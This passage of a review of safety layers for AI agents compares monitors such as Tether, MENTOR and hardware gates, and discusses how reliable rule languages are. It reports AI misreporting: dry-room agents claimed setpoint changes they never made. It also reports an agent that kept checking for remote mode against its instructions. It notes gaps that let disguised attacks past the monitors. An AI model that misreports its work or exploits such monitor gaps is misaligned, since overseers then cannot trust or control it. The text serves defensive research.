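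LeanGuard allowed no state-changing call in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. A policy that only restricts actions can't prevent this kind of harm in any mode.

### Tether judges commands by their effects

LeanGuard needs a description of what each tool does, but coding agents run arbitrary shell commands, whose names can be misleading, as `db:push` was in the Replit incident. Tether, the system that attaches sensitivity labels to files, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records the operating-system calls it makes. It holds back network requests until the policy has approved the command's effects so far. If the policy denies any effect, Tether discards the changes.

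Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second language model reviews the agent's commands:

| Monitor | Attacks stopped | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

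Tether's false-positive rate was 2.3 percent on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0 percent on LinuxArena. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the written policy blocked only 1.7 percent of harmless sessions and missed two of 145 attacks, so Tether's advantage depends on the tasks. In 50 of Tether's 74 false positives, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked, which an owner might well want to block. In another 17, the agent had read secret files, for example while searching every folder. Tether can't detect whether the agent used what it found.

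The perfect score covers only sessions in which Tether could observe and model every action. That excludes database operations, whose effects Tether doesn't model, and background processes. Tether also can't detect harmful code in a file the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 22 to 28 percent of sessions require someone or something to judge the content.

The results probably look better than they would in practice, for two reasons. The researchers refined the policy by running it on benchmark sessions, so the score partly reflects a fit to the benchmark. They also replayed recordings, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would have finished its task after the policy blocked an action.

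### MENTOR turns manuals into rules

Many organizations already have written procedures for their staff. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, convert such manuals into rules for agents. Their example is a travel manual that requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights under 500 kilometers. MENTOR works as follows:

1. One language model translates the manual into formal rules, and another writes test cases. A program compares the two, and a third model coordinates the corrections.
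2. From the rules about order, MENTOR calculates which actions are unsafe at each point and which ones bring the task closer to completion. An action is unsafe if it breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable.
3. During the task, MENTOR blocks unsafe actions and suggests a useful next step. It checks arguments separately, so it can allow an economy ticket and refuse a business-class one.
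4. It refuses to let the agent finish while a duty is outstanding, such as a booking that the user requested, unless the agent reaches a limit on the number of calls.

Like other monitors, MENTOR can't force the agent to act, but the last step makes it harder for the agent to stop too early.

The main measure was strict, because a task counted as successful only if all five attempts succeeded. These are some of the results with advice given as text:

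| Agent | Procedure | No guard | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Company operations | 62% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Airline | 34% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Retail | 23% | 26% |
| Qwen3.6 | Bank | 82% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 | Health care | 0% | 85% |

Most of the gains exceed the margin of error, except the one for Claude Haiku 4.5. The advice itself seems to help. On the operations tasks, Google's Gemma 4 scored 51 percent alone, 62 percent with AgentSpec and 72 percent with MENTOR, even though the rules for AgentSpec and MENTOR came from the same translation process. Anand and colleagues found that agents often repeated the same forbidden call when their guard only blocked them.

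MENTOR tracks the current state less reliably than LeanGuard. It follows the agent's calls and their results, and when a result is free text, another language model turns it into a fact such as "the distance is at least 500 kilometers". Open-weight models did this poorly unless the researchers trained them for it. In the database example, that model would have to decide whether a status message meant Recovering, and if it was wrong, MENTOR would apply the rules exactly, but to the wrong state. The rules translated from the manual may also be wrong even if they agree with the test cases, and weaker translation models produced worse results.

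### A trapped-ion experiment with fixed limits

A wrong command can damage laboratory equipment, whereas a wrong entry in an order can usually be corrected. At Duke University, an agent writes programs for an ion trap, a device that holds charged atoms in place with electric fields while lasers cool and measure them. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter that checks these programs.

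The filter first screens the code for forbidden constructs, then runs it in a simulator that lists every hardware operation. It compares each frequency, voltage and pulse with limits the operator has set for the device. If all are within the limits, the filter issues a token that allows that exact call once. Sensitive actions, such as switching off the trap's radio-frequency field, which releases all the ions, need a token from a person.

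The limits don't change with the state of the machine. The filter checks only each program's own commands and ignores settings left over from an earlier program. If one program leaves a laser channel on and the next turns on a second channel that feeds the same beam, both programs could pass even though the total power is too high. Wang and colleagues regard such cases as the responsibility of the operator or of the earlier program's check.

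The filter also can't follow a program whose actions depend on a measurement. In the simulator, the photon counter always reads zero, so the filter checks only one branch of the program. It is meant to reject such programs, but unusual code can hide the dependence. A rule that depended on the trap's real condition would have the same problem, because the simulator has no information about that condition.

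The team tested the filter on a second system, at the University of Maryland, with 1,932 programs. It approved all 631 legitimate calibration programs. If these were independent samples of normal work, the true rate of false rejections would probably be below 0.5 percent. However, they covered only a few standard routines with operations fixed in advance, the kind this filter handles best. The filter rejected every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit, but disguised code and gaps in the simulator let some attacks through.

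The filter remembers approved programs so that it needn't simulate them again, but it doesn't recheck them when an operator tightens a limit. A program approved under the old limit can still run unless the operator deletes its approval. The paper is also inconsistent about devices that the operator has not configured. According to its description of the design, the filter blocks them and asks a person, but according to its attack test results, they pass.

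### A sputtering system with a local mode

Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, let an agent write recipes for a sputtering system, which builds mirrors from layers of ruthenium and carbon a few nanometers thick or less. Each access key has one of three tiers. The lowest lets the agent read data, the middle one also lets it upload and run recipes, and the highest also lets it command devices directly. The tier is fixed when someone issues the key.

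Two other safeguards depend on the machine's state. The control software enforces interlocks on the same path that serves the operators' panels, so an interlock that stops a person also stops the agent. The software also refuses the agent's uploads when an operator has put it in local mode. This rule blocked the uploads three times, but the agent kept checking whether remote mode had returned, even though its instructions were to stop.

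The agent made good mirrors after two corrections. The thickness of each pair of layers was about 20 percent off target at first, then 2.26 percent and finally 0.79 percent. But the experiment exposed several faults in how the system represented its own state:

- The power supply's reading was out of date, so the agent couldn't see that the plasma had failed to ignite.
- An alarm stayed on the list until an operator reset it, even if its cause had gone.
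- The configuration had the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves the wrong way round. The author found this before the mirror runs, but the safety layer could not have noticed it.
- Nobody had defined a safe holding state, so a recipe that paused on a fault left valves open and gas flowing.
- A complete recipe ran on an empty holder, because no sensor detects whether a mirror blank is present.

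A successful reply from the software also confirms only that it accepted the command. If an interlock then blocks the action, the denial appears in a separate log. The agent has to read the device's state afterwards to check whether the action happened, and an out-of-date reading makes that check useless.

Nobody deliberately attacked this safety layer. Penkov and colleagues cite the 631 calibration programs as a result of the trapped-ion filter but ran no comparable test. The lead author owns the company that sells the control software, but the paper lists 16 defects, many of them in the company's products.

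### A dry-room plant with limits on change

The third system is an air-handling plant in South Korea that keeps a test chamber extremely dry. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let agents change one setpoint per run, either for humidity or for the temperature of the supply air. Every command passed through the same checks:

1. Is this setpoint on the list for the run?
2. Is the value in the permitted range, for example 15 to 21 °C?
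3. Has a person changed anything in the plant recently?
4. Is the step small enough, has enough time passed since the last change, and are the hourly and cumulative changes within their limits?

The list and the ranges are fixed. The remaining checks depend on recent events, so the same command can be acceptable at noon and forbidden ten minutes later. None of the checks depends on the plant's operating mode, so the same limits apply to a one-degree increase whether the drying unit is running normally or has stopped itself.

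In 14 live runs, the agents sent 61 commands, and the safety layer refused 25. Fifteen of the refused commands named the wrong setpoint, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. The agents still reached the target range in 12 of the 14 runs.

It is less clear how many of the refused commands were dangerous. Eleven would have changed the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own knowledge base recommends adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint, so some of these refusals may have blocked sensible actions. The cumulative limit of 3 °C was also tight. It let the chamber warm by only about 0.5 °C when the task's target was a rise of 0.6 °C, although 0.3 °C was enough to count. One run ended after five refusals in a row. No person changed the plant during any run, so the experiment didn't test the third check.

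In at least four runs, agents reported changes they had not made. In one, an agent sent no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with confirmed readings. A checker that accepted such reports as evidence of the plant's state would have been wrong for most of that run.

| System | Fixed limits | What varies with state or recent events |
|---|---|---|
| Ion trap | Range for each device; forbidden devices | Nothing automatic; a person approves sensitive actions |
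| Sputtering system | Tier of the access key | Interlocks; local or remote mode |
| Dry-room plant | List of setpoints; range for each | Recent human changes; size and timing of earlier changes |

The excavator with its expiring permissions goes further than all three, because it rechecks them during the motion, but it exists only in simulation.

### Advice for plants and research facilities

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions, and they ask operators to keep people in charge and design systems to fail safely.

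All three equipment systems follow the last point, because ordinary programs enforce their limits. But the guidance is a set of principles and doesn't specify which limits should change with the operating mode.

Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, give more concrete advice, based on agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility in Illinois. They tell facilities not to rely on the agent for physical safety. If the equipment's firmware or control library doesn't enforce safety limits, the developers of the agent's tools should build them in. The agent should have exclusive control of a device while operating it, but there should be a limit on how fast it can send commands, and an operator should be able to override it immediately. A person should approve actions that can't be undone.

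A limit built into a tool is less independent than a pressure trip with its own sensor, because the tool may read the same stale value as the agent.

One recommendation is a simple mode-dependent rule in which a tool marks equipment as busy while it is working and rejects further commands until it has finished. The facility's accelerator already has signals that show when one process is changing the hardware and prevent another automated process from starting. Whether equipment is busy is easier to establish than most conditions, because the program that starts the work can set the signal itself. The rule needs an exception for commands that stop the equipment, and a way to clear the signal if the program crashes before clearing it.

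## Does a more expressive rule language prevent more errors than it causes?

A more expressive rule language can distinguish situations that a less expressive one has to treat alike. Whether this prevents more errors than it causes depends mainly on how much harm a false permit does and how reliably the checker knows the mode. If the owner can undo the action, a mode-dependent rule can be worthwhile even if it is sometimes wrong. If the action destroys data, the tolerable error rate is so low that ordinary testing can't confirm that the rule meets it.

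### What a coarse rule costs

For the example database, the best rule that ignores the mode permits only reading. When Sankar and colleagues tested a read-only deployment, agents completed less than a quarter as many harmless tasks as they did without a guard.

People also get around rules that stop them from working, as the operators at Bayer's pesticide plant did. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) warn that overly narrow policies lead developers to disable protections entirely. They work at Sondera, a company that builds controls for agents, and they cite their own field testing but give no figures. If they are right, a rule with many false denials can cause false permits by leading developers to disable it.

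A language that can't express a condition may force its users to choose between permitting too much and permitting too little. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a program that translates written policies for a US government standard, which stores permissions as a graph. The program records conditions such as "after registration closes", but the language of the standard's reference software can't express them, so the program writes each one as a comment, which the software ignores. "The agent may restore a backup during an outage" would become permission to restore one at any time. A stricter version of the program leaves out every conditional permission, so the agent could never restore one.

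### What a finer rule costs

Each flag that a policy tests doubles the number of combinations. The example database has three flags and five actions, so a reviewer has 8 combinations and 40 cells to consider. With six flags, there are 64 combinations and 320 cells. At one minute per cell, the review grows from 40 minutes to more than five hours.

Modes reduce the reviewer's work. If the owner sorts the 64 combinations into six modes, the reviewer checks 64 mode assignments and a table of 30 cells, a total of 94 decisions instead of 320.

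More flags also mean more facts that can be wrong. Suppose, for example, that each flag is wrong once in 1,000 readings, independently of the others. A rule that reads three flags will then have at least one wrong in about 3 of every 1,000 readings, and a rule that reads six will have at least one wrong in about 6. Not every wrong flag changes the decision, but the owner has to work out which ones do.

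### When is a mode-dependent restore worth the risk?

An illustrative calculation shows how the two costs compare. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's restore requests come while the database is in Recovering. A needed restore is worth 500, in any currency, because it ends the outage sooner. A wrong one costs 100,000 in lost orders. Let *q* be the share of requests that come in Recovering, *B* the benefit of a needed restore, *C* the cost of a wrong one, and *e* the share of the other requests for which the checker wrongly reads the mode as Recovering. Compared with a total ban, a rule that allows restores only in Recovering gains, per request:

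*q* × *B* − (1 − *q*) × *e* × *C* = 0.02 × 500 − 0.98 × *e* × 100,000 = 10 − 98,000*e*

The rule beats the ban only if *e* is below 10 in 98,000, or about 1 in 9,800.

This assumes that every restore in Recovering is useful, that all wrong restores cost the same, and that the checker always recognizes a real outage. The last assumption matters little. If the checker missed one outage request in ten, the limit would tighten only to about 1 in 10,900. The cost of a wrong restore matters far more:

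| Cost of a wrong restore | Highest tolerable misreading rate |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 9,800 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 980 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 98 |

An owner might reduce the harm this much by having the agent restore into a separate copy or save the current data first. Either step improves the result more than a moderately better sensor would.

An owner who knows only how often the monitor fails can misjudge *e*, because *e* is a share of requests rather than of time. Suppose the monitor wrongly reports an outage for 53 minutes a year, or 0.01 percent of the time. If unneeded requests arrived evenly, about 1 in 10,000 would fall in those minutes, which is just inside the limit. But the agent probably reads the same monitor. If a reported outage makes the agent ten times as likely to request a restore, about 1 in 1,000 unneeded requests will fall in those minutes, and the ban would have been better.

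The calculation also assumes that the author wrote the rule correctly. If the rule mistakenly permits restores in Normal mode, every restore request made in that mode goes through until somebody notices the error.

### How often people write or approve the wrong rule

Researchers have measured such mistakes mostly in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about the order of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested students in a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew the language. A later study, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues' *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, added other students and 24 respondents from a specialist symposium and its attendees' research groups. These are the shares of wrong answers:

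| Group | Writing a formula | Explaining a formula | Matching a formula to an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students | 47% | 23–24% | – |
| Researchers | 28% | 15% | – |
| Students in a course on planning agents | 21–25% | 16% | 2–3% |
| Symposium group | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| Embedded-systems students | 63–66% | 39–48% | 20–27% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The pattern across columns is more reliable. Every group made the most mistakes when writing formulas, which is what a policy author has to do.

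In the 2022 study, the most common writing mistake was a missing "always". Without "always" in front, the temporal logic formula for "if the database is frozen, nobody changes the schema" tests only the first moment of the record and permits schema changes during any later freeze. Readers had trouble with "until". In this logic, "writes stay blocked until someone restores the data" also requires that someone eventually restores the data, which about half of the students in one round and nine of eleven in another overlooked.

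These results apply less to a simple mode table. Cedar evaluates its rules for every request, so authors don't need to write "always" and can't forget it. Similar mistakes become possible again when rules refer to past events, as in Dogwood. For example, AWS warns that a condition on the same action as the current request counts that request too. A rule that forbids a restore if there has been a `request` event for one in the last hour would therefore block every restore, including the first.

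Reviewers don't reliably catch such mistakes. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of formal rules would guarantee that a simulated player won a game of capture the flag. They chose among three answers and were right 45 percent of the time. They did well on rules that guaranteed a win, but usually failed to recognize rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan instead of considering every possible plan. Similarly, an engineer who pictures only an outage might approve a restore rule that also applies during a freeze.

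Translating the formulas into English didn't significantly improve the results. People who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, scored somewhat better but were just as confident when they were wrong.

In a follow-up with two possible answers, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) found in *STL* that 55 people were 65 percent accurate. Two groups constructed examples before answering, one with feedback from a program. They scored 66 and 67 percent, compared with 62 percent for the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most participants in both studies came from the general public and had only a short introduction, so engineers who review the same policy every week may do better.

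Mistakes in access control are also common in practice. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 ranking of software security risks by the nonprofit OWASP, which put broken access control first and found it in every application tested. The ranking covers missing checks in program code as well as badly written policies, so it doesn't show how often policy authors are at fault.

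### When a language model writes the rules

Language models can write rules much faster than people. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, more than 90 percent of the temporal formulas that models wrote were grammatically valid. But when the tasks were open-ended, no study reported fewer than 10 percent of formulas with the wrong meaning.

More complex rules produce more errors. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) had models translate English descriptions of 1,475 temporal formulas back into the formulas. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 69 percent correctly when the prompt included examples, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew longer and more deeply nested. A program generated the formulas at random, so many are more convoluted than anything an owner would write.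 Some of the English descriptions were also faulty, and correcting them raised the average score by 9 to 11 points. Newer models probably do better, but because complexity increases errors, there is reason to keep rules short no matter who writes them.

Mondl and colleagues translated an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar. One model writes the policy. A program then rejects invalid grammar, references to facts that don't exist, contradictory rules and rules that can never have an effect. Another model judges whether the policy matches the original text.

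Mondl and colleagues tested this on an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Earlier researchers had programmed 23 of those rules by hand. Mondl's team replayed recorded sessions from that earlier work, including 300 sessions of ordinary tasks in which the hand-written rules were already active. The new policy blocked 85 of the 86 sessions in which the agent tried to change a record.

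The study presents this as evidence that its policy covers more of the written rules. That may be true, since the written rules require confirmation before every change and the recorded agents apparently didn't ask for it. But a policy that blocks nearly every change also makes an agent almost read-only. The study didn't measure whether agents could still do their work, or compare its policy with one known to be correct.

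### What AutoCedar's verifier catches and misses

AutoCedar, the system that Vatsa and colleagues built, separates deciding what the policy should do from writing it:

1. A model proposes the vocabulary, such as the types of users, actions and resources. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves each entry.
2. The model states each written requirement as a small Cedar condition. The reviewer sees it in plain English beside the original sentence.
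3. A program combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must permit, and a ceiling limits what it may permit.
4. The model writes the policy, and Cedar's analysis compares it with the floors and ceilings. If a comparison fails, the model receives an example and learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy.

For the database, a floor could require the policy to permit restores in Recovering, and a ceiling could exclude them in every other mode.

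When Vatsa and colleagues supplied the floors and ceilings, AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks. In a harder test, AutoCedar had to derive the floors and ceilings from written requirements, and the researchers checked its policies against correct ones they had withheld. Its policies matched in 178 of 200 cases, while policies the same model wrote directly matched in 132.

Three of the other 22 runs didn't finish. The remaining 19 produced policies that passed every formal check but were wrong because their floors or ceilings were wrong. In 17 of them, a floor required the policy to permit something that the correct policy denies. So about 9 percent of the finished policies contained a false permit that the verifier had certified. Real requirements may be harder, because the ones in this test were unusually explicit.

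The vocabulary can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, band members may download their own album. If the vocabulary records only that a user is a "band member", members of any band can download it, and no later check can detect the mistake. An owner with several databases could make a similar error by recording an outage without recording which database it affects.

The study by Habib and colleagues shows how much it helps to check a rule's meaning as well as its structure. In earlier work, they inserted errors into correct policies, such as granting access to a patient's whole record instead of one identifier. Tests of the policies' structure caught 9.2 percent of these errors. Their new system turns each rule back into an English sentence and asks a model whether the source text states it. The system sent 10.5 percent of 714 sentences to a person for review, including 26 of the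 31 it had translated wrongly. It missed the other five, which would have gone into force.

### The argument for a limited language

Cutler and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that expressiveness conflicts with speed, safety and precise analysis, and they designed Cedar to give up some expressiveness. Cedar rules can't run general loops or change any data. These limits let a program compare two policies without missing a difference or reporting one that isn't real. Cedar could still express the permissions of two sample applications from OpenFGA, another policy language. The limits don't affect the four-mode table, but they exclude rules about earlier calls.

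They also point out that the usual alternative is to write permissions into an application's code, where a programmer can easily leave out a "not" or nest two conditions wrongly. The same mistakes are possible in a limited language, but they are easier to find.

Critics can reply that this kind of analysis doesn't check the real system. It can prove that the policy denies a restore whenever the request contains "Normal", but it can't prove that the request contains "Normal" whenever the database is serving customers. In the break-even calculation, the analysis reduces the chance that the rule is wrong but doesn't change the misreading rate *e*.

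Analysis also can't supply a requirement that nobody has written. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, who designed Agenra, encountered this in their own example of an agent that sends Alice the public part of a report. Their original policy allowed only public data, but that included public text unrelated to the report. A further rule required the text to come from the tool that removes confidential fields. An attacker's text could pass through that tool as well, so the policy needed another condition. Agenra could express all of these rules, but its designers first had to realize they were needed.

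The reply is correct, but it applies equally to expressive languages. A limited language at least lets the owner rule out some mistakes and put the remaining effort into the mode signal.

### Comparing the remedies

Owners can reduce these errors by using few modes, reviewing the differences between policy versions, running a new policy without enforcing it, or replaying past actions.

| Remedy | Mistakes in the rule | Ordinary work blocked by the rule | Wrong mode signal |
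|---|---|---|---|
| Few modes | Fewer opportunities for them | May increase it | Fewer conditions to get wrong |
| Review of differences | Finds them if the reviewer knows the right decision | Finds it on the same condition | Doesn't find it |
| Log-only trial | Finds them in modes that occur during the trial | Finds it | Finds it only if someone checks the real state |
| Replay of past actions | Finds them in recorded situations | Finds it | Finds it only if the records show the real state |

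The best argument for using few modes is that the policy then has fewer cells and conditions. The evidence that simpler rules are easier for people to review is weak. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity, although all their formulas were fairly short. An owner who merges modes should also check whether the merged mode denies any needed actions.

Cedar's policy comparison gives the reviewer an example of a difference between policies, so the reviewer judges one concrete case instead of reading a formula. The surveys of temporal logic support this approach, because people made far fewer mistakes with examples than when writing formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) extends the idea by having users label sequences of events as acceptable or not, instead of writing rules. A program then eliminates every candidate formula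 that disagrees with a label.

For the database, one such sequence might be "freeze, outage, restore". An owner can probably judge this sequence more easily than the formula that forbids it, but only if the program shows it to them. A comparison also can't show whether a change is safe, only what has changed. In Agenra's report example, raising the limit on sends from one to two keeps every existing task working but also lets the agent send the report twice.

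On AgentCore, an owner can run a Dogwood policy in LOG_ONLY mode, which records the policy's decisions without enforcing them. This is a good way to find false denials before they disrupt customers. Any existing protection has to stay in force during the trial. The trial also doesn't show how the agent would react to a refusal.

The main weakness of such trials is that they can miss rare modes. If a database has two outages a year at random times, a one-month trial has only about a 15 percent chance of including one, so it might never test the restore rule in the situation the owner wrote it for. Rehearsing an outage on a copy of the database would test the rule sooner.

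Replaying past actions can cover years of records in minutes, including old outages. It requires the system's state at the time of each request, which many logs don't contain. An owner who replays only the agent's commands, with the mode the monitor reported, will repeat the monitor's mistakes without noticing them.

Confirming a very low error rate, whether by trials or replay, takes many requests. If a test finds no misreadings in *n* independent requests, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 9,800, the owner would need about 29,400 unneeded restore requests with no misreadings. An agent that makes ten restore requests a week would take about 58 years to produce that many. If a safety copy cut the cost of a wrong restore to 1,000, the owner would only need to show a rate below 1 in 98. That would take about 294 unneeded requests,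 which the same agent would produce in 30 weeks.
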